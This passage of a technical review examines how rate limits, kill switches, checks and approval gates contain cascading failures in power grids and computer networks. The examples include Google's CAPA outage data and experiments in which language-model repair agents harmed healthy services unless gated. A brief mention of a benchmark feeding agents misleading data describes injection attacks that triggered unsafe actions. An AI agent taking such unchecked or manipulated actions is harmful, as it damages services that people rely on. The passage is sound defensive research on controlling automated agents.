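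In the branching model, the measure reduces the number of initial failures but lets r drift upwards. If it halves the initial failures while r goes from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected total number of failures doubles.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that only blackouts lead to upgrades. That assumption would not hold for a utility that built for forecast demand or treated every operator intervention as a warning. The simulation also simplifies the physics of the grid and makes line failures partly random. It is good evidence that a limit can backfire in this way, but it does not estimate how often real limits do.

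Computer services can use up their safety margin in a similar way. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that level of traffic, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

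### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave the name *metastable failure* to cases where a temporary trigger overloads a system and the system's own responses keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Retries are the usual reason the overload persists. They sustained more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied.

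*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect in a small simulation. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client that gets no answer resends its request every four steps. After a short surge in traffic, the server clears the backlog and recovers. After a longer one, the queue fills with retries of requests that the server has already answered. The server spends its capacity on these retries while new requests wait and time out, which produces more retries. The backlog keeps growing even after traffic returns to 30 requests per step.

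Huang and colleagues give a condition under which this cannot happen:

**Safe load = normal capacity ÷ largest possible amplification**

Amplification is the factor by which the system's responses multiply its load or shrink its capacity. A cap on retries limits the amplification they can cause. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the company's handbook, describes two such caps. One allows each request three attempts, which can push the load to nearly three times its original level. The other, a *retry budget*, lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which limits the load to about 1.1 times its original level.

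The difference grows quickly when several layers of software each retry, because the factors multiply. The safe loads below follow from the formula, assuming retries are the only source of amplification.

| Retry rule | Largest amplification | Safe load, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, one layer | 3 | 33% |
| 10% retry budget, one layer | 1.1 | 91% |
| Three attempts at each of four layers | 3⁴ = 81 | 1.2% |
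| 10% retry budget at each of four layers | 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 | 68% |
| No cap | Unlimited | None |

Few companies would run their servers at 1.2% of capacity. Google's remedy is to let only the layer directly above the overloaded one retry, so that retries multiply the load only as much as they would with a single layer.

The table also shows that a limit on retries helps if it is tight enough for the load the operator actually runs. This resolves an apparent disagreement between Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who write that a finite number of retries does not eliminate metastability, and Huang and colleagues, who recommend lowering the maximum. The simulated server runs at 86% of capacity, which is far above the safe load of 33% under a cap of three attempts but just below the safe load of 91% under a 10% retry budget.

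A budget set as a percentage also works for any number of clients without a central counter. With a 10% retry budget, 500 clients together still add only about 10% to their combined traffic, whereas Smith and Pai's hourly cap allows more changes with every router added. But the budget also blocks useful retries. If a brief fault makes 30% of requests fail, the clients can retry only about a third of them, even if a second attempt would have succeeded.

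Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer original requests before retries, so that every answer settles a waiting request and the backlog shrinks. Making clients wait longer after each failure, known as *exponential backoff*, also works but delays the answers. Google's servers instead treat retries and new requests alike, because a rejected request can go straight to another server that may have room. That makes sense when only a few servers are overloaded, which Google regards as the typical case. If all of them are overloaded, Google advises clients to stop retrying.

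A system above its safe load can still recover if the trigger ends soon enough. A system running at 80% of capacity recovers if its load has grown by less than a factor of 1.25 when the trigger ends. A limit that only slows the growth therefore gives engineers more time to end the trigger.

Some loops need a limit on timing instead of quantity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming company, where a controller kept a minimum number of servers active. When servers were too overloaded to send their regular heartbeat signals, the controller put them to sleep and woke others. Servers went to sleep immediately but took longer to wake, so the remaining servers became overloaded in the meantime and missed their heartbeats too. The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely.

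Their redesigned controller delays each sleep command by more than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the controller waits for a signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the controller waits 10 seconds for a signal, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. They prove that the number of active servers then recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, assuming that crashed servers eventually return and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

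### What a bound does to a feedback loop

Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thought Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their idea, because control engineers have long known about such problems. Control theory also gives the best account of the side effects of bounds.

When a controller reaches its limit, it *saturates*, meaning that its correction stops growing even if the deviation continues to grow. Many controllers also keep a running total of past deviations, called an *integrator*, so that they respond more strongly to a deviation that persists. During saturation this total keeps rising without increasing the correction, which engineers call *integrator windup*.

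For example, a controller adds each minute's shortage of capacity to a running total and runs that many extra servers, up to a bound of 10. After the total reaches 10, a shortage of 5 units continues for 20 minutes and raises the total to 110. The shortage then turns into a surplus of 5 units, but the controller keeps all 10 extra servers running for another 20 minutes while the total falls back to 10. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the total while the controller is at its bound. An hourly budget can also make a controller respond to a shortage that has ended, if the software queues blocked actions and releases them all when the next hour begins.

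Saturation is most dangerous in an *unstable* system, where deviations grow unless something corrects them. Stein (2003) warns about this combination in *Respect the unstable*, with examples that include the Gripen, a fighter aircraft that crashed while landing on an early test flight in 1989. He notes that unstable systems are harder to control, that their controllers must keep working, and that even with a controller they are stable only within a limited range.

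The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered that a controller that damps disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. In a stable system the two effects balance on a logarithmic scale, but in an unstable one the amplification always outweighs the damping. For someone balancing a stick on a hand that can follow movements up to two cycles a second, Stein's reasoning gives a minimum amplification of about 2.2 if the stick is one metre long and 4.8 if it is 25 centimetres long. Halving the speed of the hand has the same effect as shortening the stick to a quarter of its length. Approval steps and rate limits also slow a controller down, so they can make an unstable system much harder to control.

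A one-line model shows why the range of recovery is limited. Let *x* be the deviation from the desired state and *u* the correction:

**x(next) = 1.2x − u, with u at most 1**

Each step adds 20% to the deviation x, and the controller can subtract at most 1. At x = 5, the growth is exactly 1, so the two can cancel. The controller can shrink a deviation below 5, but one above 5 keeps growing however well the software works.

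| Starting deviation | Controller | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | On | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | On | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | On | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Off | 2.5 | 6.2 |

Doubling the bound on u to 2 would extend the range to 10. A steady outside push of 0.5 per step would shrink it to 2.5, because half of the maximum correction would be used to cancel the push. The bound an operator sets to prevent excessive corrections therefore also limits how large a disturbance the system can recover from.

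### When a kill switch is safe

With the controller switched off, deviations in this model grow by 20% a step. If an operator switches it off when the deviation is 1 and back on eight steps later, the deviation has reached 4.3 and the controller can still correct it. After nine steps the deviation is 5.2, and switching the controller back on no longer helps. If the deviation is already 4 when the controller is switched off, the operator has only one step in which to switch it back on.

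If the growth factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, deviations would shrink by 20% a step without the controller, and the operator could leave it off indefinitely. A kill switch is safe only where the system is stable without its controller. Switching off retries is safe because the retries themselves sustain the overload. Switching off the health checker is usually safe too, because the requests lost to broken servers do not multiply. An aircraft that cannot fly without its flight computer is not stable in this way, so its designers have to provide a backup controller instead of an off switch.

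Whether a limit contains a cascade can also depend on the time of day. If a controller adds servers as traffic grows, an operator can safely stop it at three in the morning, but stopping it before the morning rush leads to an overload. A successful test in a quiet hour is therefore poor evidence that the switch is safe.

One way to make a complicated controller safe to stop is to give it a less critical job. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends using the model only as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the system stable from millisecond to millisecond. If the model stops responding, the fast controller keeps the last settings it received, which is a form of failing static.

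Du and Chan reason that the whole system stays near its target if the fast controller can tolerate small disturbances and the language model's errors are bounded. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and they identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The assumption about errors is the weakest part of the argument, because a language model can occasionally return a setting that is far from correct. A fixed bound on the settings the fast controller accepts would at least limit the size of that error.

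### One threshold on many devices

The limits discussed so far each apply to one controller, but operators often copy a setting to thousands of devices. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* (2024) draws on a standard model in which each node fails once enough of its neighbours have failed, and notes that the cascade's size depends on how these thresholds are distributed among the nodes.

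Suppose 100 devices switch off when the voltage falls too low. Each one that switches off lowers the voltage by a further 0.05 points. A disturbance lowers the voltage from 100 to 89.

- **Thresholds spread evenly from 80 to 90:** The disturbance switches off 10 devices. They lower the voltage by 0.5 points, which switches off 5 more, then 2 or 3, and the cascade ends at about 20.
- **Thresholds spread evenly from 85 to 90:** The disturbance switches off 20 devices. They lower the voltage by a full point, which switches off another 20, and this continues until all 100 are off.
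- **Every threshold at 90:** All 100 switch off at once.

In the branching model, r is 0.5 in the first case, because each device that switches off causes an average of half another device to switch off. Narrowing the thresholds to half the range doubles r to 1. When all the thresholds are equal, the devices fail together instead of one after another, so they form a single failure domain. If each device has a 1% chance of meeting a disturbance that switches it off, 100 independent devices will practically never switch off together, but with a shared threshold and a shared disturbance the chance is 1%. Backup devices with the same setting therefore add little protection. Both power grids and computer networks have had outages of this kind.

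A shared threshold can do better in small disturbances. If all 100 devices were set to 85, a fall in voltage to 89 would switch off none of them, whereas the evenly spread settings lose 20. The operator would have fewer small failures but would lose all 100 devices whenever the voltage fell below 85. With spread thresholds, the devices with the highest settings will switch off in disturbances that they could have survived.

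The same reasoning applies to timing. If thousands of programs retry one second after a network fault, their requests arrive together and can cause the next fault. Google therefore recommends adding a random delay to each retry. It also warns that keeping settings in one central store lets operators change every server quickly but risks synchronised failure. A mistaken threshold would reach every server at almost the same moment.

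### What the models leave out

An operator can use these models only after identifying the process that spreads the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a metastable failure requires a loop of components in which each can push the next away from stability. Breaking the loop at any point prevents the failure, but the designer has to find it first. In one incident they cite, an air-conditioning fault overheated a server, and a temperature controller put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A model of requests and queues would not have shown this loop because it would have left out temperature.

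*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulators and service emulators to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. This helps with feedback loops that engineers already suspect. Bronson and colleagues considered protection against unknown loops an open problem, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their own method a modest first step.

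Estimates of r have a similar weakness. They are based on outages that happened under the old limits, but a new limit can change how people run the system, as it did in the simulated grid. Large cascades matter most but are rare, so the records contain the least information about them.

The calculations also assume that the limit works. A limit might be designed to cut r from 0.95 to 0.80. If it fails at random half the times it should act, r is about 0.875 and the expected total is 8 failures instead of 5. If a software fault disables it completely in half of all cascades, the expected total is 12.5.

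## Simulations and controlled tests of limited controllers

The most direct way to measure a limit's effect is to run the same controller with and without it under the same conditions. Few companies would try that on a live network, so researchers use simulators and small test systems.

### A check between the decision and the network

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) tested a check on controllers that divide a link's capacity among several queues of packets. At each *tick*, a fixed time step that can be as short as a millisecond, the controller proposes how much to send from each queue. If the proposal would break one of the operator's limits, such as a maximum length for each queue, the check replaces it with the closest action that stays within the limits.

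To keep a queue within its maximum, the action must satisfy

**Amount removed ≥ current queue + largest possible arrivals − maximum queue**

Suppose a link can send 100 units per tick from two queues, each with a maximum of 90 units. Queue A holds 80 units and may receive up to 40 more, so the link must remove at least 30. Queue B holds 50 and may receive up to 60 more, so the link must remove at least 20. If the controller proposes sending 5 units from A and 95 from B, the check changes these amounts to 30 and 70.

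If the link slows to 40 units a tick and is not allowed to drop packets, no action meets both requirements. The check then reports that the constraints are infeasible, applies a fallback that keeps the shortfall small, and logs the missing 10 units. The mathematical guarantee holds only on ticks when the check finds an allowed action. It also requires that arrivals stay within the declared maximum, the queue estimate is valid, and the equipment delivers the promised service.

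Bilal and colleagues compared four controllers. The first applied every proposal unchanged, and the second did the same but raised an alarm when it broke a limit. The third clipped proposals with a simple rule, and the fourth used the full check. Measurements and actions were delayed, as they are on real networks. Queues crossed their limits earlier and for longer with unchanged or clipped proposals than with the full check. The full check reduced violations as long as the constraints were feasible. The failure of clipping matters because many operators rely on fixed ranges, which do not adjust to how full the queues are.

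The check's benefit depended on the quality of the controller's proposals. It made little difference to delay or throughput when the controller served queues in proportion to their length, or even when it chose at random. When the controller was designed to starve a queue, the check consistently shortened the longest 1% and 0.1% of delays and restored the lost throughput across repeated runs. Bilal and colleagues present these results as graphs, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

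When they raised the load beyond the link's capacity, the check used its emergency action far more often and the queues grew. The check protects against a bad controller but can do little about a shortage of capacity. In the earlier ten-server example, a check like this could have refused the second removal. With only eight servers left, it would have had no allowed action unless it could also drop some of the work.

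The guarantees for several devices combine only under a condition that resembles *r* < 1 in the branching model. If traffic circulates between devices, an increase in the arrivals that one device must allow for has to be smaller when it returns to that device. In the simulation, the slowest delays rose sharply as the ratio of the returning increase to the original one approached 1.

The check took about 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 microseconds for 512 queues, which is about a third of a one-millisecond tick. These times exclude the controller's own computation.

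### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers were constraining untrusted controllers in this way long before language models. In the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, well-verified one as backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the system reaches an unrecoverable state. The general approach is called *runtime assurance*.

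In the one-line model from the theory section, deviations grow by 20% a step and the controller can recover only from those below 5. If the complex controller's worst mistake is to add 1 to the deviation, 3.4 becomes 5.1 in one step, so the monitor has to hand over control at about 3.3. If the monitor checks only every second step, it has to hand over at about 1.9, and the operator gives up the better controller much more often.

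Bilal and colleagues' check corrects one action and leaves the complex controller in place, whereas Simplex replaces it with a simple controller that must keep the system safe by itself. An aircraft can have a simple controller that holds it level, but nobody has a simple, trusted program that can repair any broken cloud service. Designers of repair agents therefore have the service return to its previous state as a fallback.

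### Undoing repairs that make things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system for cloud services from four language-model agents, which detect a fault, diagnose it, try to repair it and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and never at the same time. The system scores the condition of the service before and after each attempt:

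**Severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines**

Someone has to choose the weights. The repair agent may run up to 20 commands in one attempt. If the severity is higher afterwards, the undo agent reverses the changes. Otherwise, they stay. Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*. In one of their examples, a bad software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

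The rule restricts how an attempt may end, but users still experience the severity of 30 until the undo is complete. This is a serious gap if the harm can spread before then. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between attempts never exceeds its starting value, but they assume that an undo restores the old state exactly. They acknowledge that exact restoration is difficult for data inside applications and for effects outside the system.

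To see what the undo step contributed, they ran versions without it on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of faults in small test clouds. The table shows how many problems each version solved using the model GPT-4o.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid the effects of the failed attempt. On ITBench, undoing them made no difference. In eight of the ITBench problems, the agent could clear the fault just by restarting the failed programs, because the fault-injection software did not recognise the restarted copies. Real faults such as a wrong setting would usually survive a restart, so AIOpsLab is probably the better guide. But the comparison counts only solved problems, not how often each version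 left the service in a worse state, which the rule is meant to prevent.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of steps the agent could take. It solved no problems with three steps, about 54% with ten, and hardly more beyond 15. This sets a minimum for a useful step limit, but they didn't measure damage, so the results don't show how high the limit can safely go.

### Repair agents with and without gates

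Two experiments from 2026 directly measured the damage done by automated controllers' repairs. In one, *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler injected faults into a demonstration social network made of ten services and let GPT-4 agents repair it. In one version, the agents could run any command. In another, they could choose only from seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic, and a small trusted program checked each plan before executing it. A third version added a separate agent to review the plan. Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10% for over 30 seconds.

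The unrestricted agent did harm in 27 of 30 live runs. The restricted agent did none in 30 runs, and the version with a reviewer did none in 50. In a separate simulation of 100 incidents per version, the unrestricted agent did harm in 77% of incidents, the restricted agent in 24%, and the version with a reviewer in 4%. Bindschaedler attributes the difference between the live and simulated results to a deliberately pessimistic simulator, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the unrestricted agent did harm more often live than in the simulation. In both tests, the restrictions prevented most of the harm.

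The restricted agents completed nearly 300 live runs without measurable harm, including further tests with other faults and a second application. A gate that let through one harmful repair in 100 would have about a 5% chance of completing that many runs without harm, but one that let through a harmful repair in 1,000 would have a 74% chance. If those rare failures start a cascade, they are the ones that matter most.

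For services behind the front page, the safer agent was slower than having no agent. Kubernetes restarted failed programs by itself in about 10 seconds, while the agent took about 23, mostly because the language model took 13 seconds to respond.

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same demonstration social network and repeated each of five faults 100 times. Their gate, GuardedAct, tries each proposed repair on a simplified replica of the service, then either carries it out automatically or passes it to a person.

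| Method | Healthy services harmed | Runs repaired within 5 minutes | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five kinds of action | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Same limits plus replica and gate | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35.0% |

The fixed rules did nearly as much damage as the unrestricted model, so the problem is not limited to language models. Limiting the kinds of action prevented a little under half of the harm. Testing on the replica prevented most of the rest and added about eight seconds per action. Some of the improvement in repairs may be due to the people who reviewed a third of the actions, since the other methods had no human review.

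An operator can adjust the gate through a single threshold. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%. But the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%, and the repair rate dropped from 94% to 65%. Each action passes if its score reaches the threshold, which is 0.6 by default:

**Score = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)**

*B* is the disruption the replica predicts, and *B*max is the largest *B* among the repairs proposed for the same incident. *r* is how easily someone can reverse the action, from 0.1 for a restart to 0.9 for restoring an old configuration.

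The formula has two weaknesses that are hidden by the average results. Restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.9, so it passes at the default threshold however much disruption the replica predicts. The score also depends on the other proposals. A restart with a predicted disruption of 2 scores 0.55 if the worst proposal has a disruption of 4, and the restart is sent to a person. If the language model adds a proposal with a disruption of 10, the same restart scores 0.82 and runs automatically. An absolute limit on disruption would avoid both problems.

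Gates also help when someone feeds an agent misleading data. *NetInjectBench* (2026) recorded unsafe actions in 59% to 96% of attacks on three small undefended models. It recorded none when a fixed policy gate protected one of those models.

The pilot study *ANI-Gamut* (2026) suggests that separating the equipment can matter more than the design of the agent's tools. It gave agents several ways to configure a shared network, from low-level commands to complete, pre-tested transactions. The higher-level tools made the agents more reliable but did not change the rate of damage to other customers. The network kept each customer's routes separate, which contained any mistake, and agents that ran into difficulty tended to abandon the task. Some conditions had as few as four runs, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the theory that smaller failure domains limit a cascade regardless of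 what starts it.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and current models would probably propose fewer harmful repairs, so the harm rates for unrestricted agents are out of date. A gate may help less with a better agent, just as Bilal and colleagues' check hardly affected a well-behaved controller.

### An alarm budget on a simulated power grid

In the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, entrants write software agents that keep a simulated grid supplied. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review of an earlier edition, describes limits on how often an agent could act on the same equipment and how much it could do at once. In the 2021 edition, an agent could typically make changes at only one substation per five-minute step and act on the same equipment only once every 15 minutes (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a power network with trust*,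 2021). A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could start a cascade. A simulated opponent also disconnected a line about once a day.

Every entrant faced the same limits on actions, so the scores show how well software can run a grid within those limits but not how much the limits helped. The 2021 edition also introduced a budget for alerting the human operator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this budget as a way to avoid overactive agents. Each alarm used one unit of the budget, which was capped at three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so an agent could raise one alarm every 16 hours on average.

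An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the grid failed, and 35 minutes before was ideal. An agent that avoided failure received the full 100 alarm points, and one that failed without a valid alarm lost 200. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and running costs 70%.

| Entrant | Overall score | Operation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
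| Second | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| Third | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |

The top two agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. The winner's other three alarms came too late, only 10 minutes before the failure. One of the runner-up's misses occurred because it used its last alarm 75 minutes ahead, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another as the failure approached. The runner-up lacked the budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. The winner used alarms more sparingly because it raised one only after failing to find a sequence of actions that would relieve an overload.

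Marot and colleagues then tested a simple alarm rule, which warned of an overload whenever a line was out of service. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that took no action, but in only 10 for one that tried to fix overloads. The active agent solved some of the problems after the alarm, so those alarms wasted the budget. Adding a forecast of the next line failure raised the figures to 21 and 13. A capable controller can therefore be harder to supervise than a passive one, because the failures it does not prevent are harder to predict. The same difficulty would affect any rule for when a network agent should call an engineer.

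### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used limits that their designers had tuned for the test. Cai and colleagues set their risk labels using 50 past incidents and their reversibility scores using 30 recorded recoveries, and an operator with different equipment would have to repeat that work. Bilal and colleagues did test one wrong setting, a declared maximum for packet arrivals that was lower than the real traffic. Their check still approved some actions that met the declared limit, but delays grew because the limit didn't match the traffic. The check could flag the excess only after the packets had arrived.

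None of the comparisons included a gate that crashed, loaded the wrong settings or ran outdated code. Bilal and colleagues treat the software that translates limits into constraints as trusted, and Bindschaedler trusts the program that executes the plans. The measured reductions in harm therefore apply to limits that work as designed. They also come mostly from one agent repairing one fault, so they reveal little about how hundreds of agents behave when each stays within its own budget.

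The test systems are also small. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) limited a repair planner with budgets, approval steps and a cap on simultaneous repairs, and ran it on a cluster of four machines. By comparison, Bindschaedler found in records from Alibaba that restarting one service typically affects eight services, and in the worst case 177. According to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for safeguards such as checking an agent's actions and rolling them back comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

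Scale also makes it harder for a gate to identify dependencies between services. Bindschaedler's gate infers these dependencies from records of requests passing between services, and when the system records only half of the requests, the gate detects 46% of the connections. If each connection had the same independent chance of being detected, the gate would detect all three connections in a chain only about 10% of the time. It could then approve a restart without accounting for the services that would fail next. The replica that Cai and colleagues built has a similar weakness, because its predictions rely on a complete map of the connections between services, and those connections can change quickly.

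## Measurements from Google's data-centre networks

The most detailed evidence of how limits perform on a large network over several years comes from Google. Small test clusters cannot provide such evidence. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits that Google places on its own network automation and analyses outages from 2018 to 2022, when the company was gradually introducing those limits.

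CAPA, short for "containment and prevention architecture", covers the networks that connect the servers inside Google's data centres. Each of these *cluster networks* has its own switches and controllers, which both software and people change often. On average, a cluster network has a hardware repair every 35 minutes and a controller upgrade every two weeks. At least 58% of cluster network outages since 2018 resulted from management operations like these.

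### Why only one layer may change the network

Google divides its network systems into three layers:

- **Production layer:** the switches that carry traffic and the controllers that program routes into them.
- **Workflow layer:** the software that decides what should change, such as where to add capacity or which switches to upgrade.
- **Regulation layer:** a small set of services between the other two, which check each requested change against Google's limits and carry it out if it passes.

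The production layer accepts changes only from the regulation layer. Dozens of teams and hundreds of engineers maintain Google's network software, and if every program had to enforce the limits itself, one missing check could cause an outage. Under CAPA, even a workflow with a serious bug is subject to the same limits as every other workflow. Unlike Smith and Pai's per-router budgets, these limits apply to the total number of operations across the fleet.

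Controllers in one cluster network are not allowed to send commands to another or, with a few exceptions, to depend on services outside their own network. A faulty controller can therefore damage its own cluster but has few ways to affect others.

### One operation, step by step

Suppose technicians have installed new links between a cluster network and Google's long-distance network. Traffic crosses that boundary over four bundles of links, each with its own power, cooling and controller. The workflow now has to tell each controller about its new links, one bundle at a time:

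1. **Permission.** The regulation layer checks that the workflow may make this request.
2. **Rate limit.** It checks how many similar operations are under way. Separate limits apply to small groups of switches, clusters, zones, regions and the whole fleet, and the operation must satisfy all of them.
3. **Health check.** It looks for lost packets and confirms that the rest of the network has enough capacity.
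4. **Drain.** It moves traffic off the bundle in small steps. If a health check fails partway, it can move the traffic back.
5. **Change.** The workflow sends the new configuration, which goes through the same checks.
6. **Restore.** The workflow asks for traffic to return to the bundle and then starts on the next one.

Because the drain comes first, an unexpected side effect affects equipment that is carrying no traffic. As of 2024, CAPA could automatically undo an unfinished drain, but not a completed drain or the change that followed it.

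The rate limit controls how fast a mistake can spread. For example, Google can require 15 minutes between operations on the four bundles and limit how many clusters undergo these operations at once. A faulty configuration then takes at least 45 minutes to reach all four bundles in a cluster. This delay helps only if a person or an automated system notices the fault in that time.

### How drains act as a capacity budget

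Google builds most parts of a cluster network from four independent units, three of which can carry the necessary traffic. Draining one unit uses up the spare capacity, so a request to drain a second has to wait until the first is back. An unplanned failure also uses up the spare capacity, so planned work on the other three units has to wait for the repair. Where there are only two units, as in the network that links controllers to switches, CAPA allows a drain only if both are healthy.

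Unlike a fixed cap of five repairs an hour, this budget tightens as the network loses capacity. Suppose each of four bundles can carry 100 units of traffic, actual traffic totals 250 units, and CAPA requires 300 units of capacity to remain. A faulty update cuts the capacity of each bundle it reaches to 80 units without raising an alarm.

| Bundle being drained | Capacity of the other three | Rate limit alone | With the capacity budget |
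|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 280 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Third | 260 | Allowed | – |
| Fourth | 240 | Allowed, and traffic exceeds capacity | – |

Liu and colleagues call this kind of gradual damage a "slow wreck". Some rate limiting was in place during most of the outages they studied, but it only spaced out the operations while the network deteriorated.

### Five years of outages

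Google measures outages by having servers constantly send test packets to one another. An incident counts if a cluster network loses at least 5% of these packets for at least five minutes. The published series includes only incidents that a management operation triggered. It is adjusted for the number of switches in the fleet and scaled so that the 2018 value is 1.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
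|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Between 2018 and 2022, incidents fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%. An outage that hits ten cluster networks can count as ten or more incidents, so these figures reflect how far outages spread as well as how often they begin. This makes them useful for studying cascades, but one widespread outage can account for most of a year's total.

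The number of incidents dropped sharply between 2019 and 2020 and then stayed roughly level. Total duration nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022 but remained far below the 2018 figure. Because there were so few large outages, the differences among the last three years may be due to chance.

### The outage of June 2019

The 2019 spike is largely due to one outage, which Google Cloud (2019) traced to two wrong settings and a software bug. Google's data centres use automation that stops programs before maintenance begins. The settings allowed it to stop the network's controllers, and the bug let a single maintenance event stop them in several physical locations. At 11:45 Pacific time on 2 June, the automation shut down controllers that Google had made redundant so that they would not all fail together.

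The network at first failed static, meaning that it kept using its last routes, but this lasted only a few minutes. Networks use a protocol called BGP to exchange information about which destinations they can reach, and by default BGP treats a neighbour as down after three missed signals, even if the neighbour's switches still work. The affected locations lost their BGP routes, and the traffic overloaded the remaining capacity.

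Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete for the same congested network. They lowered the priority of less important traffic, and at 13:01, 76 minutes after the incident began, they halted the maintenance automation. This kill switch did not restore service by itself, because the stopped controllers had lost their configuration. Engineers had to rebuild and distribute it, and full service did not return until 16:10.

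Google's planned fixes included saving the configuration locally and making the network fail static for longer. CAPA now gives the routers at a cluster's edge a second, rarely changed set of routes, which may be slower but keep traffic moving when BGP fails. Before the 2019 outage, Google had separated the switches and controllers into failure domains but had overlooked the program that scheduled the controllers. Liu and colleagues conclude that proper separation could have limited the outage to one cluster.

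The paper attributes 73% of cumulative incident duration to this outage but does not specify whether that covers 2019 or all five years. Without the outage, the 2019 figure would be about 1.6 if the percentage covers only that year, or about 0.35 if it covers all five. In the second case, the rest of 2019 was already better than 2020.

### Which limits would have helped

Liu and colleagues also reviewed all of the period's outages that began with a management operation and asked which parts of CAPA had helped or would have helped. More than one part could apply to the same outage.

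| Mechanism | Share of outages | Number, if there were 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limiting, monitoring and stopping on failure | 74% | 14 |
| Protected capacity | 47% | 9 |
| Backup routes when BGP fails | 21% | 4 |
| Separation of failure domains | 11% | 2 |
| At least one of these | 84% | 16 |
| None | 16% | 3 |

Google did not publish the number of outages, but 19 is the only total below 38 that fits all six percentages. If there were 19, a stricter judge who rejected two of the 16 favourable cases would lower the 84% to 74%. The team that built CAPA made the judgements, although Google does require engineers to reproduce the conditions of each outage in a test environment and confirm that new safeguards work.

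Counting outages equally also understates the value of separation. Separation applied to only about two of them, but one was the June 2019 outage, which lasted longer than all the others combined if the 73% covers the whole period. Separation therefore ranks last in this table, even though it might have prevented the most harm.

The largest figure, 74%, covers rate limiting, monitoring and stopping together, so it doesn't show how many outages a rate limit alone would have prevented. The outages that developed slowly suggest that the number is much smaller.

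### Where the limits worked

The limits succeeded most clearly when a bug altered Google's model of how every cluster network should look. Automation that compares the model with the real networks found differences everywhere and tried to reconfigure all the switches. Each part of that control loop worked correctly, but the target was wrong. The rate limit let only a few operations through, the drain rule kept those few from causing congestion, and the growing backlog set off an alarm.

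In another case, a workflow wrongly skipped some switches when it sent out new settings. A later software upgrade crashed those switches because the new software could not read their old settings. The regulation layer detected that capacity had fallen below the safe level and stopped the upgrade before it crashed more switches. Google has no complete list of such near misses, so these cases show that the mechanisms can work but not how reliably they do.

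### Where they failed

A limit can cause the problem it is meant to prevent. In one case, a bug made a drain withdraw routes at the edge of a cluster network before the switches inside had finished moving traffic away, and the network dropped packets on and off for seven minutes. The rate limit helped keep the damage small.

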